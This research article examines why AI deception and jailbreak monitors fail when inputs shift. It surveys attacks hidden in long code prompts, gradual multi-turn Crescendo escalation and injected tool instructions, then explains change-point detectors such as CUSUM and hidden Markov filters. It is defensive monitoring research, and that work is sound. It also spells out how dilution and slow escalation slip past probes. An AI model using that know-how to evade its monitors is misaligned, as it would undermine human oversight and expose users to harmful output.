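An actor who says something false on stage isn't lying, so a lie detector shouldn't flag it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that many tests of deception detectors ignore the possibility that a false statement isn't a lie. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal.

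One example comes from MASK, a published test of honesty. The model plays a secret service agent at a facility that has had a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, and described its own "ramrod straight" posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When asked separately about such prompts, larger and newer models mostly judged them unlikely to occur in real use. Gemini almost always stopped role-playing when told it could. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, although the model may have been trying to write fiction rather than deceive anyone.

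In another test, a user said that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help them build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter, but this was a poor attempt at deception because the model then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan.

Smith and colleagues also suggest that a prompt can change what a model believes. When Gemini was told in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. If the prompt had changed its belief, Gemini's claim to be Qwen was mistaken but not dishonest. Detecting statements that a model knows to be false is difficult for the same reason, since it also requires establishing what the model believes in the current context.

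Von Klinski and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says. They checked consistency by sampling five answers to each question. They chose this definition because a user who receives false information can suffer the same harm whatever the model's motive. The definition is reasonable for a misinformation monitor, but meeting it doesn't show that the model intended to deceive.

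Whether a monitor has failed depends on what it was meant to detect. Not flagging a false statement in role-play may be correct for a detector of deceptive intent but wrong for a detector of false claims. A misuse monitor should still flag harmful content in role-play, because working instructions for a cyberattack are just as useful when a fictional hacker gives them. If testers of a shift detector count every lie detector that doesn't flag role-play as a failure, they will credit the shift detector for unnecessary alarms.

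### Very long prompts

The argument about belief doesn't apply to Google DeepMind's tests of probes for Gemini, because those probes were built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, chose thresholds using only short prompts, and then tested the probes on several other kinds of input. The table shows the error rates of three probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text and judged it directly. Each rate is a share of whole prompts or conversations.

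| Test | Linear probe, average over tokens | Attention probe | Rolling attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 14% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Long attacks missed | 99% | 88% | 3% | 6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63% | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70% | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 48% | 43% | 42% | 21% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
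| Harmless multi-turn security talk flagged | 8% | 3% | 11% | 20% |

The long attacks hid a harmful request in huge amounts of code, and the comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averages over the whole prompt is very unlikely to detect a request hidden this way. Suppose the request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and every harmless token scores −1. The average is 2 with 100 harmless tokens around the request, but falls to −0.999 with 900,000, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look informative, but its weights still spread over the entire prompt.

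The rolling attention probe averages over only ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. For the window ending at token t, it calculates:

v̄ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ, for j from t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its attention weight. The final score is the largest v̄ₜ in the prompt, so harmless code elsewhere cannot dilute it.

Taking the highest value creates the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each harmless window had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt with 1,000 windows would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a prompt with 900,000 windows would raise one 59% of the time. One probe that took the maximum over single tokens caught all the long attacks but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

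Another comparison suggests that the probe's direction still worked in long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe as usual, but at test time they replaced the overall average of its token scores with the peak of a moving average. The probe then missed 2% of long attacks, compared with 99% using the overall average, but it also flagged 14% of harmless long prompts. The individual token scores must still have contained most of the information needed to detect the attacks, which is encouraging for any method that follows the scores token by token.

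An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also worked, reducing missed long attacks to 1.3%, but it was 22 times as expensive to train. AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly modify and test programs, found a probe that needed only short training prompts. That probe missed 5% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts.

### Attacks spread over several turns

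Failures on multi-turn attacks, in which the user escalates gradually, were harder to fix. The training data already included conversations of this kind, yet the rolling attention probe missed 26% of them. The moving-average probe missed only 5%, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which suggests that its scores for the two groups overlapped heavily. Gemini 2.5 Flash also made many errors on both groups, so some of the difficulty seems to come from the conversations themselves. Several results have wide error bars, so small differences between probes are weak evidence that one is better.

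Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a different internal signal on multi-turn attacks. Their detector, GradSafe, uses gradients instead of activations. A gradient shows how a small change to each of the model's internal weights would affect its prediction of a given text. GradSafe pairs a user's message with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient for a selected set of weights. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so the score is:

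S = cos(g, u)

Here g is the gradient for the new message and u is the average gradient for a set of known harmful prompts. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Sheta and colleagues computed this score for groups of consecutive user messages and took the highest score in the conversation.

On Llama 3.1 8B, 537 jailbreak conversations written by people were compared with two sets of harmless ones. The AUROC for three-message groups was 0.98 against 183 synthetic conversations about subjects like cooking and travel, but fell to 0.76 against 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. The threshold chosen on the synthetic data flagged 9% of the synthetic conversations and 91% of the real ones. Some WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates even though they were counted as harmless, but these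 are unlikely to explain such a high rate.

Recalibration would have helped only partly. With the threshold reset to flag 10% of the WildChat conversations, the detector caught 40% of the attacks. Scoring each message separately raised this to 51%, and giving the detector more of the conversation at once generally made it worse. Sheta and colleagues think harmless messages dilute the harmful signal, much as code diluted it in Gemini's long prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, the detector was only slightly better than chance and did best with all the user's messages together.

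The detector did even worse on Crescendo, an automated attack that leads a model towards harmful content through a series of innocuous requests. On 149 conversations in which the attack had succeeded, the AUROC was 0.50 with single messages and 0.31 with groups of three, which means that the grouped attack messages usually scored lower than those from ordinary conversations. Crescendo's messages were formal and neutral, while real users often wrote about emotional or sensitive subjects. The harmful material appeared mainly in the model's replies, which were not part of the detector's input. Sheta and colleagues tried subtracting a baseline for the context, removing directions common in harmless text, and building a reference from multi-turn attacks, but none of these beat the original method.

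### When only the threshold is wrong

A monitor's threshold can fail even when the monitor seems to rank inputs well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset didn't carry over to another, and that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Model updates can also make a monitor less reliable, a problem that *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines.

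Gao found a similar problem in a test of agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. An attacker hid instructions in a tool's output, and each monitor had to predict from the agent's activations whether the agent would obey them. Gao allowed ten attempts at each task and chose thresholds so that safe attempts would trigger an alarm in at most 10% of tasks. On the test tasks, safe attempts triggered the two main monitors in 19% and 20% of tasks. A simpler monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold that allowed for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 tasks that contained an unsafe attempt. This estimate is rough because there were so few such tasks.

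### Sorting the failures

The three kinds of shift help explain which remedy might work, although real failures often combine them. The table gives the most likely kind for each failure.

| Failure | Kind of shift | Would a new threshold help? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth direction on the topic of a role-play | Meaning shift, with the direction reversed | No |
| Earlier lie detectors under a persona prompt | Meaning shift, from partial merging to reversal | Rarely |
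| Averages over very long prompts | Classes merge in the average but not in the token scores | Probably not, but a different way of combining scores would |
| Maximum scores on harmless long prompts | Upward score shift | Yes, at the cost of missing more attacks |
| Gradient detector on real conversations | Upward score shift with partial merging | Partly |
| Gradient detector on Crescendo | Meaning shift, with the ranking partly reversed | No |

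An off-axis shift leaves the monitor working, so none of these qualifies. The nearest example is the set of generic questions in the Gemma conversations. The context had changed enough to reverse the direction for one topic, yet the probe still separated true from false answers about basic science. A shift detector that raised an alarm there would be correct for the conversation's topic but would give a false alarm for almost every other topic.

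The failures also differ in whether they contain a change point. A new role or a harmful request buried in code can cause a failure partway through a conversation. But a real user's conversation may differ from synthetic calibration data from the first message to the last. A shift detector that takes its baseline from the start of each conversation would not detect this difference. A detector that compares the conversation with the original calibration data might raise an alarm immediately, but if that data is as unrealistic as the synthetic chats were, it could raise alarms for most users.

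## How do change-point statistics work, and how fast can they be?

Change-point statistics combine weak evidence from many observations. A single token's score rarely proves that anything has changed, because harmless tokens sometimes score high too, but a run of slightly high scores can be convincing. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the best-known method, CUSUM, in a 1954 paper on industrial inspection, and others later worked out how quickly any such method can detect a change. The shortest possible delay is often a few dozen tokens for a well-behaved stream of scores, but it can be many times longer for activations, which are not well behaved.

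### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a score x follows the distribution p₀ before a change and p₁ after it. The evidence for a change in one observation is its log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ(x) = log(p₁(x)/p₀(x))

This is positive when x is more likely under p₁ and negative when it is more likely under p₀. If both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean rises from 0 to 1, the log-likelihood ratio is x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2, which simplifies to x − 0.5. An observation of 1.3 adds 0.8 to the evidence, and one of 0.2 subtracts 0.3.

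If the detector knew when the change might have happened, it could add up the evidence from that point. CUSUM doesn't know, so it uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum. In practice, this means starting again from zero whenever the sum becomes negative:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t))), with S₀ = 0

The detector raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h. Here are five observations worked through by hand:

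| Observation | Evidence | Sum without resets | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −0.9 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes at the fifth observation. Without resets, the sum would be only 1.1, because it would still include the negative evidence from the first two observations. The last reset also gives an estimate of the change point, here just after the second observation. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies CUSUM to the model's uncertainty at each token of a prompt and uses the last reset to estimate where an adversarial passage begins.

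### False alarms and delay

The average run length to false alarm is the mean number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. A higher threshold increases both the run length and the detection delay. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to see by eye. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 observations after it occurred, but with a threshold of 1 it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

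*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM to detect when a reasoning model has settled on an answer. It sets the threshold using the standard result that a threshold of h gives an average run length of at least e^h. A threshold of ln 10,000, or about 9.2, is therefore enough to guarantee an average run length of 10,000 tokens. This bound is conservative. For the shift in the example above, a threshold of 9.2 gives an average run length of about 64,000 tokens, and 7.4 would be enough for 10,000.

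A run length of 10,000 tokens sounds long, but if replies average 500 tokens, it means one false alarm every 20 replies.

The simplest alternative to CUSUM is a Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm whenever a single observation exceeds a threshold. A monitor that takes the highest token score works this way. In our example, a run length of 10,000 would require a threshold of about 3.7 standard deviations, and the chart would then take about 300 tokens on average to detect a rise of one standard deviation in the mean. It is much better suited to large shifts, which it can detect at the first token.

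### Lorden's bound

The speed of detection depends on how different the two distributions are. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average evidence that one observation provides after the change:

D(p₁‖p₀) = ∫ p₁(x) log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) dx

With natural logarithms, D is measured in nats. For two normal distributions with the same spread and means δ standard deviations apart, D is δ²/2. Before the change, the evidence is negative on average, which keeps the CUSUM statistic close to zero.

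In 1971, Gary Lorden proved a limit on how quickly any detector can respond. For a detector with an average run length of γ, the delay is at least about:

delay ≈ ln γ / D(p₁‖p₀)

The detector needs roughly ln γ nats of evidence before it can raise an alarm, and each observation supplies D nats on average. The table gives the resulting delay in tokens for three run lengths and three sizes of shift.

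| Run length | Shift of 1 standard deviation | Shift of ½ | Shift of ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 9 | 37 | 147 |
| 10,000 tokens | 18 | 74 | 295 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 28 | 111 | 442 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only nine tokens of delay, but halving the size of the shift makes the delay four times as long. Using a score that shifts more when the regime changes therefore shortens the delay far more than setting a threshold that allows more false alarms.

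Lorden's worst-case measure of delay averages over the observations after the change, but assumes the least favourable change time and earlier observations. He showed that CUSUM reaches the bound as the run length tends to infinity. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes this as the first optimality result for the problem. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that a slight variant of CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure at every run length.

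The formula is only approximate at practical run lengths. Here it gives the right order of magnitude but overestimates the delays. For normally distributed data and a run length of 10,000, a more exact calculation gives CUSUM delays of about 15 tokens for a shift of one standard deviation and 49 for a shift of half a standard deviation, compared with 18 and 74 in the table.

Delay also depends on how often the detector receives a score. With one score per turn, the 18-token delay becomes 18 turns, which is longer than the 15-turn conversations that Lu and colleagues recorded. Scoring every token gives the detector many more observations, although neighbouring tokens contain much of the same information.

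### Shiryaev's Bayesian version

Albert Shiryaev took a different approach in 1963, assuming that the change has a fixed probability ρ of happening at each step. His detector calculates the probability p_t that the change has already happened, given the observations so far. At each new observation it first allows for a change at this step, and then applies Bayes' rule:

q = p_{t−1} + (1 − p_{t−1})ρ

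p_t = qL / (qL + 1 − q), where L = p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t)

With ρ = 1%, the five observations in our example give probabilities of 0.7%, 0.7%, 3.7%, 6.8% and 20%. The detector raises an alarm when the probability exceeds a chosen limit. If ρ is correct, no other rule has a shorter average delay for the same chance of raising an alarm before the change. A probability is easier to interpret than a CUSUM score. But engineers would have to estimate ρ from real traffic, and it could differ greatly between ordinary users and attackers.

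### When the new distribution is unknown

CUSUM needs both p₀ and p₁. Engineers can estimate p₀ from harmless conversations, but they usually don't know how the next jailbreak will change the scores, and a wrong guess can delay detection. Suppose a CUSUM with a run length of 10,000 is designed for a one-deviation shift, but the actual shift is half that. The average evidence after the change is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the sum reaches the threshold only through random variation. This takes about 73 tokens, compared with 49 for a CUSUM designed for the smaller shift. If the actual shift is a quarter of a deviation, the one-deviation design takes about 520 tokens, compared with 150 for a CUSUM designed for that shift.

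The generalised likelihood ratio avoids the guess by trying every possible shift and keeping the one that fits best. For a bell curve whose mean moves by an unknown amount, the statistic is:

G_t = max over n of (sum of the last n observations)² / (2n)

In our example, the last three observations add up to 3.8, and 3.8²/6 is 2.4, the highest value for any n. This is slightly more than the CUSUM value of 2.3, because the best-fitting shift is 1.27 instead of the 1 that CUSUM assumes. The method also finds the best fit to random noise, so it needs a higher threshold.

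It also takes a lot of computation, because the detector has to reconsider every possible starting point at each new observation. Limiting it to a recent window reduces the computation, but the best window length depends on the size of the shift, which is unknown (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022, *E-detectors*). Another option is to average the likelihood ratio over a range of possible shifts. Xie and colleagues report that almost any choice of weights for this average gives the shortest possible detection delay, to a first approximation.

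A third option is to learn the log-likelihood ratio from examples. If engineers train a classifier to distinguish observations made before a change from those made after it, using equal numbers of each, the classifier's log-odds estimate this ratio. CUSUM can then handle complicated inputs. However, the training requires examples of the shift, so a new kind of jailbreak may produce little evidence of a change.

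### The cost of an imperfect score

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives a formula for how much an imperfect score delays an alarm. Let Y be the amount that one observation adds to the CUSUM, with an average below zero before the change and above zero after it. Then:

delay ≈ ln(run length) / I, where I = ω × (average of Y after the change)

Here ω is the positive number for which e^(ωY) averages 1 before the change. I is the evidence the score provides per observation, and it can't exceed the KL divergence. If Y is normally distributed with similar spread before and after the change, I is approximately g²/(2σ²), where g is the gap between the two means and σ is the standard deviation.

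In our example, g and σ are both 1, so I is 0.5. If the score also contained independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, σ² would be 2 and I would fall to 0.25. The delay at a run length of 10,000 would double, from 18 tokens to 37. Rescaling a probe's output, for example by multiplying every score by ten, can't make the detector faster because it changes the gap and the spread by the same factor.

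Itkin applied this analysis to hallucinations, passages where a model's text becomes unsupported or false. The detector used 33 measurements per token, computed from the text and the model's token probabilities. Together, these contained an estimated 3.5 nats of evidence per token, which gives a minimum detection delay of 1.3 tokens at a run length of 100. The learned score captured only 0.78 nats, which raised the predicted delay to 5.9 tokens, and the measured delays were even longer. Reshaping the score with a flexible curve recovered only 12% more evidence.

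Much of the missing evidence was in the spread of the measurements. The change in their averages accounted for only 0.4 of the 3.5 nats. A detector that tracks only the mean can miss a change in spread entirely. Such changes matter for a safety monitor, as in the earlier example where only the standard deviation of harmless scores grew, from 1 to 1.5. The correct evidence for that change is 0.28x² − 0.41, which treats high and low scores alike. It provides 0.22 nats per token, enough to detect the change in about 42 tokens at a run length of 10,000.

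### Betting that something has changed

The methods so far need a known distribution for harmless scores. A newer family of methods replaces the distribution with a game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new observation at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. Under those odds the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large gain is evidence of a change. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, makes this precise:

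Pr(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

If nothing has changed, a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting wealth by 20. An engineer can therefore check the wealth after every token and stop at any time without increasing this chance.

The likelihood ratio is one such bet. Multiplying the wealth by p₁(x)/p₀(x) is fair under p₀ because the average of that ratio is exactly 1. In the five-observation example, the wealth ends at e^1.1, or about 3. This wealth process is an example of what statisticians call an e-process, which is any non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 no matter when the gambler chooses to stop, provided that nothing has changed.

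A conformal test martingale makes similar bets without needing to know p₀. It ranks each new score among earlier ones, giving a number p between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. One simple bet, which Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use as a building block, multiplies the wealth by 1 + (p − 0.5). Suppose the ranks are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9:

| Rank | Multiplier | Wealth |
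|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.51 |
| 0.95 | 1.45 | 2.19 |
| 0.90 | 1.40 | 3.07 |

If the ranks stayed at 0.9, the wealth would pass 20 after six more observations.

If each score is ranked among all earlier ones, the scores that follow a change join the comparison group and soon look normal, as *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains. Ranking against a fixed set of harmless scores avoids this, but a small set gives inaccurate ranks, and a gambler could profit from the inaccuracy even if nothing had changed. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) subtract a penalty from each bet to allow for this. With a simple version of the penalty and 200 reference scores, the average rank has to differ from 0.5 by more than about 0.1 before the bets make money. A half-deviation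 shift moves the average rank to 0.64, but a quarter-deviation shift moves it only to 0.57, so the detector would usually miss it however long it ran. With 1,000 reference scores, the required difference falls to about 0.04.

### Rare false alarms or none at all

Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A guaranteed average run length is much weaker, since a false alarm can still be certain to happen eventually, and early false alarms can be common. For example, a detector that raised a false alarm at the first token in half of all streams and at token 20,000 in the rest would have an average run length of about 10,000.

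Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, describes a middle option. An e-detector is a statistic whose average, whenever one stops, is at most the number of observations so far. With an alarm threshold of b, the chance of a false alarm in the first t observations is at most t/b. The exponential form of CUSUM, e^S, is an e-detector. If the statistical assumptions hold, a threshold of 10,000 for e^S limits false alarms to 5% of harmless 500-token replies.

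Controlling the chance of ever raising a false alarm can slow detection, because the gambler may lose money before the change and have to win it back afterwards. In our example, a likelihood-ratio bet loses about 0.5 nats per token while the text is harmless and gains 0.5 per token after the change. If the change comes after 1,000 harmless tokens, the gambler would typically need another 1,000 tokens to return to the starting wealth. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that standard conformal methods can have detection delays proportional to the time before the change.

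Starting a new gambler at every observation solves this, because at least one gambler will have lost nothing when the change comes. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) traces this idea to Lorden, who started a new test at each observation and raised an alarm when any test succeeded. If every gambler starts with a wealth of 1, the method controls the run length, and CUSUM's reset amounts to following the richest gambler. If the gamblers' starting wealth adds up to 1, the method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

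In the second case, later gamblers start with less, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Ignoring smaller terms, it is:

delay ≈ (ln(1/α) + ln t₀) / D

Here t₀ is the number of observations before the change. With α = 5% and a shift of one standard deviation, the delay is about 20 tokens after 1,000 harmless tokens and 29 after 100,000. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this logarithmic growth in delay as t₀ increases. On simulated scores and corrupted images, their restarting method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier methods when the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations.

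### Thousands of dimensions

The theory applies to any kind of observation, including an entire activation, but the detector must be designed for a particular kind of change. Suppose the 8,192 numbers in a Llama-3.3-70B activation were independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a jailbreak raised one of them by 1. For a detector designed to monitor that number, Lorden's formula would give a delay of 18 tokens at a run length of 10,000.

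If the direction of the shift is unknown, a detector might instead measure each activation's squared distance from the origin. This distance averages 8,192 with a standard deviation of 128. The jailbreak raises the average by 1, or 1/128 of a standard deviation, so the delay is about 300,000 tokens. Averaging the activations over a window before measuring the distance would reduce the delay to roughly 500 tokens, still far more than the 18 needed when the direction is known.

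Estimating the distributions is also difficult. In Itkin's study, a CUSUM that treated the 33 measurements as independent and normally distributed detected changes more slowly than a linear classifier with no memory, and adding measurements made it worse. With thousands of dimensions, errors in the estimated distributions could easily outweigh the real evidence of a change.

In practice, it makes sense to monitor a few scores, such as a probe's output or a position on the Assistant Axis. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that reducing the data to a score loses evidence unless the score preserves the likelihood ratio. Some of that loss is useful, because a detector that reads only the probe's score won't respond to off-axis shifts that don't affect the monitor. But it can also miss a change in what the scores mean if their overall distribution stays the same.

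### Dependence between tokens

Basic CUSUM assumes that observations are independent of one another, both before and after the change, but activations aren't. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested two language models on ordinary text and found that the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variation in an activation. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) broke activations into simpler features and found that a feature's signal persists after the tokens that activate it.

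When neighbouring scores are correlated, random variation can look like a lasting change. If one harmless token scores high, the next few probably will too, and CUSUM counts each as new evidence. In Itkin's study, the correlation between neighbouring scores was 0.94, and the threshold had to rise about 22 times as much as it would with independent scores to get the same increase in the logarithm of the run length.

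The textbook way to avoid double counting evidence is to compare each observation with what the previous ones predict, using p₁(x_t | past) and p₀(x_t | past) in the likelihood ratio. Xie and colleagues describe conditions under which this version of CUSUM is still nearly optimal. Once the double counting is removed, however, each token provides little new evidence.

If neighbouring scores in a simple process have a correlation of 0.94 and the mean suddenly rises by one standard deviation, the first score after the change provides about 4.3 nats of evidence. Each later score is largely predictable from the earlier ones and adds only about 0.015 nats. Reaching 9.2 nats therefore takes about 320 tokens, compared with 18 if the scores were independent. If the change were too gradual to produce the initial jump in evidence, it would take about 600 tokens even with the shift at its full size.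 These figures depend on the assumed process. In Itkin's experiment, the usual correction for dependence predicted a delay roughly ten times the detector's actual delay.

Xu and colleagues argue that CUSUM is robust to dependence because it remains consistent under mild conditions. Consistency means the detector will find a lasting change given enough data, but it doesn't guarantee the false-alarm rate at a particular threshold. The guarantee for bets also depends on how the observations arise. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) can test for a watermark token by token because a random-number generator makes the relevant values independent in unwatermarked text, but nothing comparable makes activations independent.

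### Topic changes in harmless text

Activations also change during harmless conversations, such as when a user moves from a recipe to a tax return, or when the text switches between the user's messages and the model's replies. Lubana and colleagues found that activations become more complex as the text gets longer, even within a single passage. A detector that treats the opening of a conversation as normal may therefore raise a useless alarm about a real change in distribution, simply because the conversation has continued.

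Xie suggests looking for a change in the distribution of scores conditional on the conversation so far. Standard conformal methods assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information, but Xie warns that this assumption is hard to justify for deployed models.

Prinster and colleagues try to make monitoring adapt to harmless changes. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a hospital whose patients become younger. The model already works well on younger patients, so an alarm would be unnecessary. Their method detects the new mix of patients, gives more weight to reference cases that resemble them, and raises an alarm only if the model's errors still look unusual. A similar method could give more weight to harmless conversations on the current topic. However, measuring those errors requires the correct answers,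 and an activation monitor rarely has labels showing whether a conversation was really harmful.

Another approach is to define "no change" more broadly. Shin and colleagues let the distribution vary before the change as long as it meets some condition, such as having an average below a fixed limit. They used this to detect an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, without assuming that the team's games were independent or similar to each other.

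For a probe score between 0 and 1, the condition might be that the expected next score, given everything so far, is at most 0.1. Multiplying the wealth by 1 + 2(x − 0.1), where x is the next score, would then be a safe bet in any harmless text that met the condition, whatever the topic. Dependence between consecutive scores makes this condition hard to satisfy. If harmless scores average 0.05 but the latest is 0.5, a correlation of 0.94 between consecutive scores puts the expected next score at about 0.47. The engineer would have to raise the limit well above the usual harmless average, which would make real shifts harder to detect.

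A more practical method is to set the threshold by experiment. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect when a model gets stuck repeating itself, and measures the false-alarm rate because the theoretical guarantee doesn't hold. To do the same for a shift detector, an engineer could run it on many complete harmless conversations, record the highest CUSUM value in each, and choose a threshold that only 5% of those values exceed. This works however the tokens within a conversation depend on each other, as long as the conversations are independent of one another and similar to future ones. The threshold also accounts for topic changes if they are as common in the test conversations as in real use.

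### Slow drift

When a shift develops gradually, the early observations provide little evidence. Suppose the scores are independent and their mean rises steadily by one standard deviation over 1,000 tokens. The evidence at each token grows with the square of the shift so far. Even a detector given the exact slope and starting point would need about 380 tokens to collect 9.2 nats of evidence. By then the mean would have risen by 0.38 standard deviations, and a monitor calibrated to flag 1% of harmless messages would flag 2.6%.

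A CUSUM designed for a sudden one-standard-deviation shift would probably take longer, because the evidence from each token is negative on average for the first 500 tokens. A detector that continually updates its reference data might never raise an alarm, because the reference could shift as fast as the activations drift. An attacker who escalates slowly would benefit from both weaknesses. Keeping the reference data fixed removes the second weakness but makes the detector more likely to react to harmless changes of topic.

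## How can a model with hidden regimes be fitted to activations?

CUSUM is designed to detect one lasting change, but a conversation can move in and out of several role-plays. A hidden Markov model allows for repeated switching. It represents the stream as being in one of a few unobserved regimes at each token, and estimates the probability of each regime from the observations. Researchers have fitted such models to activations, mostly to study how language models reason. The fitted regimes help predict the next activations, and a related method recovered most of the jailbreaks that a safety probe had missed. It is much less certain that the regimes correspond to anything distinct inside the language model.

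### The forward filter

A hidden Markov model consists of the probabilities of moving from each regime to every other regime at the next token, and a distribution of observations for each regime. *Hidden Markov Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the standard algorithms for working with both.

With two regimes, the forward filter updates a single number p_t, the probability that the second regime is active given everything observed so far. Let a be the chance of entering the second regime at any token and b the chance of leaving it. Before reading each token, the filter allows for a switch in either direction:

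q = p_{t−1}(1 − b) + (1 − p_{t−1})a

Bayes' rule then turns q into p_t, as in Shiryaev's detector. That detector is the special case in which b is zero, so a change is permanent.

Suppose a is 1%, b is 5%, the conversation starts in the first regime, and each of the next four tokens is three times as likely under the second regime as under the first.

| Token | Probability before reading it (q) | Probability after reading it (p) |
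|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

The first token has little effect because the second regime starts out so improbable, but by the fourth token the two regimes are about equally likely. If each of the next three tokens is three times as likely under the first regime, the probability of the second regime falls to 0.25, then 0.10, then 0.04.

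CUSUM is slower to register a return. Each token in the example adds ln 3, or about 1.1, so after 100 tokens the sum is about 110, and it takes 100 opposite tokens to bring it back to zero. Engineers can reset CUSUM after an alarm, but they then need a separate rule to decide when the regime has ended. The filter's probability never rises above 0.97 in this example, because there is always some chance that the regime has just ended, and four opposite tokens bring it down to 0.10.

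However, engineers have to give the filter more information: the number of regimes, the transition rates and a distribution for each regime. If the chance of entering the second regime were 0.1% instead of 1%, the probability of being in that regime after the same four tokens would be 0.10 instead of 0.52, and it would not exceed 0.5 until the seventh token.

Like basic CUSUM, the filter double-counts evidence when neighbouring tokens carry overlapping information. If tokens two to four only repeated the information in the first, the correct probability after four tokens would be 0.05. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) uses a filter to estimate, during a piece of mathematical reasoning, whether the final answer will be correct, and describes that filter as misspecified for the same reason.

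In their experiments, when the filter was given a single score at each step, its probabilities had a lower squared error than a moving average in all nine settings. But in eight of the nine, it was worse at ranking correct attempts above incorrect ones than the best of several simpler methods. When it instead received the cluster that the model's activations fell into, it ranked attempts better than those methods in seven settings, although a flexible classifier given the same information matched some of these gains. Filtering a weak probe's scores may therefore make them better probabilities without making them much better at separating harmful conversations from harmless ones.

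### Learning the regimes from data

Engineers rarely know the regimes in advance, so they estimate them with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. EM starts from a guess and computes the probability of each regime at each token. It then uses those probabilities as weights to re-estimate each regime's distribution and the transition rates. It repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. To choose the number of regimes, researchers usually fit several models and compare them with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

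EM estimates the regime at each token using the tokens that come after it as well as those before. In the example above, the filter gives a probability of 0.03 that the second regime is active at the first token, but using all four tokens raises that probability to 0.35. Later tokens are fine to use when fitting a model, but a live detector doesn't have them. A chart that divides a finished conversation into neat regimes can therefore make detection look much easier than it is.

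The regimes are also unlabeled. Someone has to look at examples from each one to find out whether it contains role-play, code or an attack, and EM may number the regimes differently the next time it runs.

### Regimes with their own dynamics

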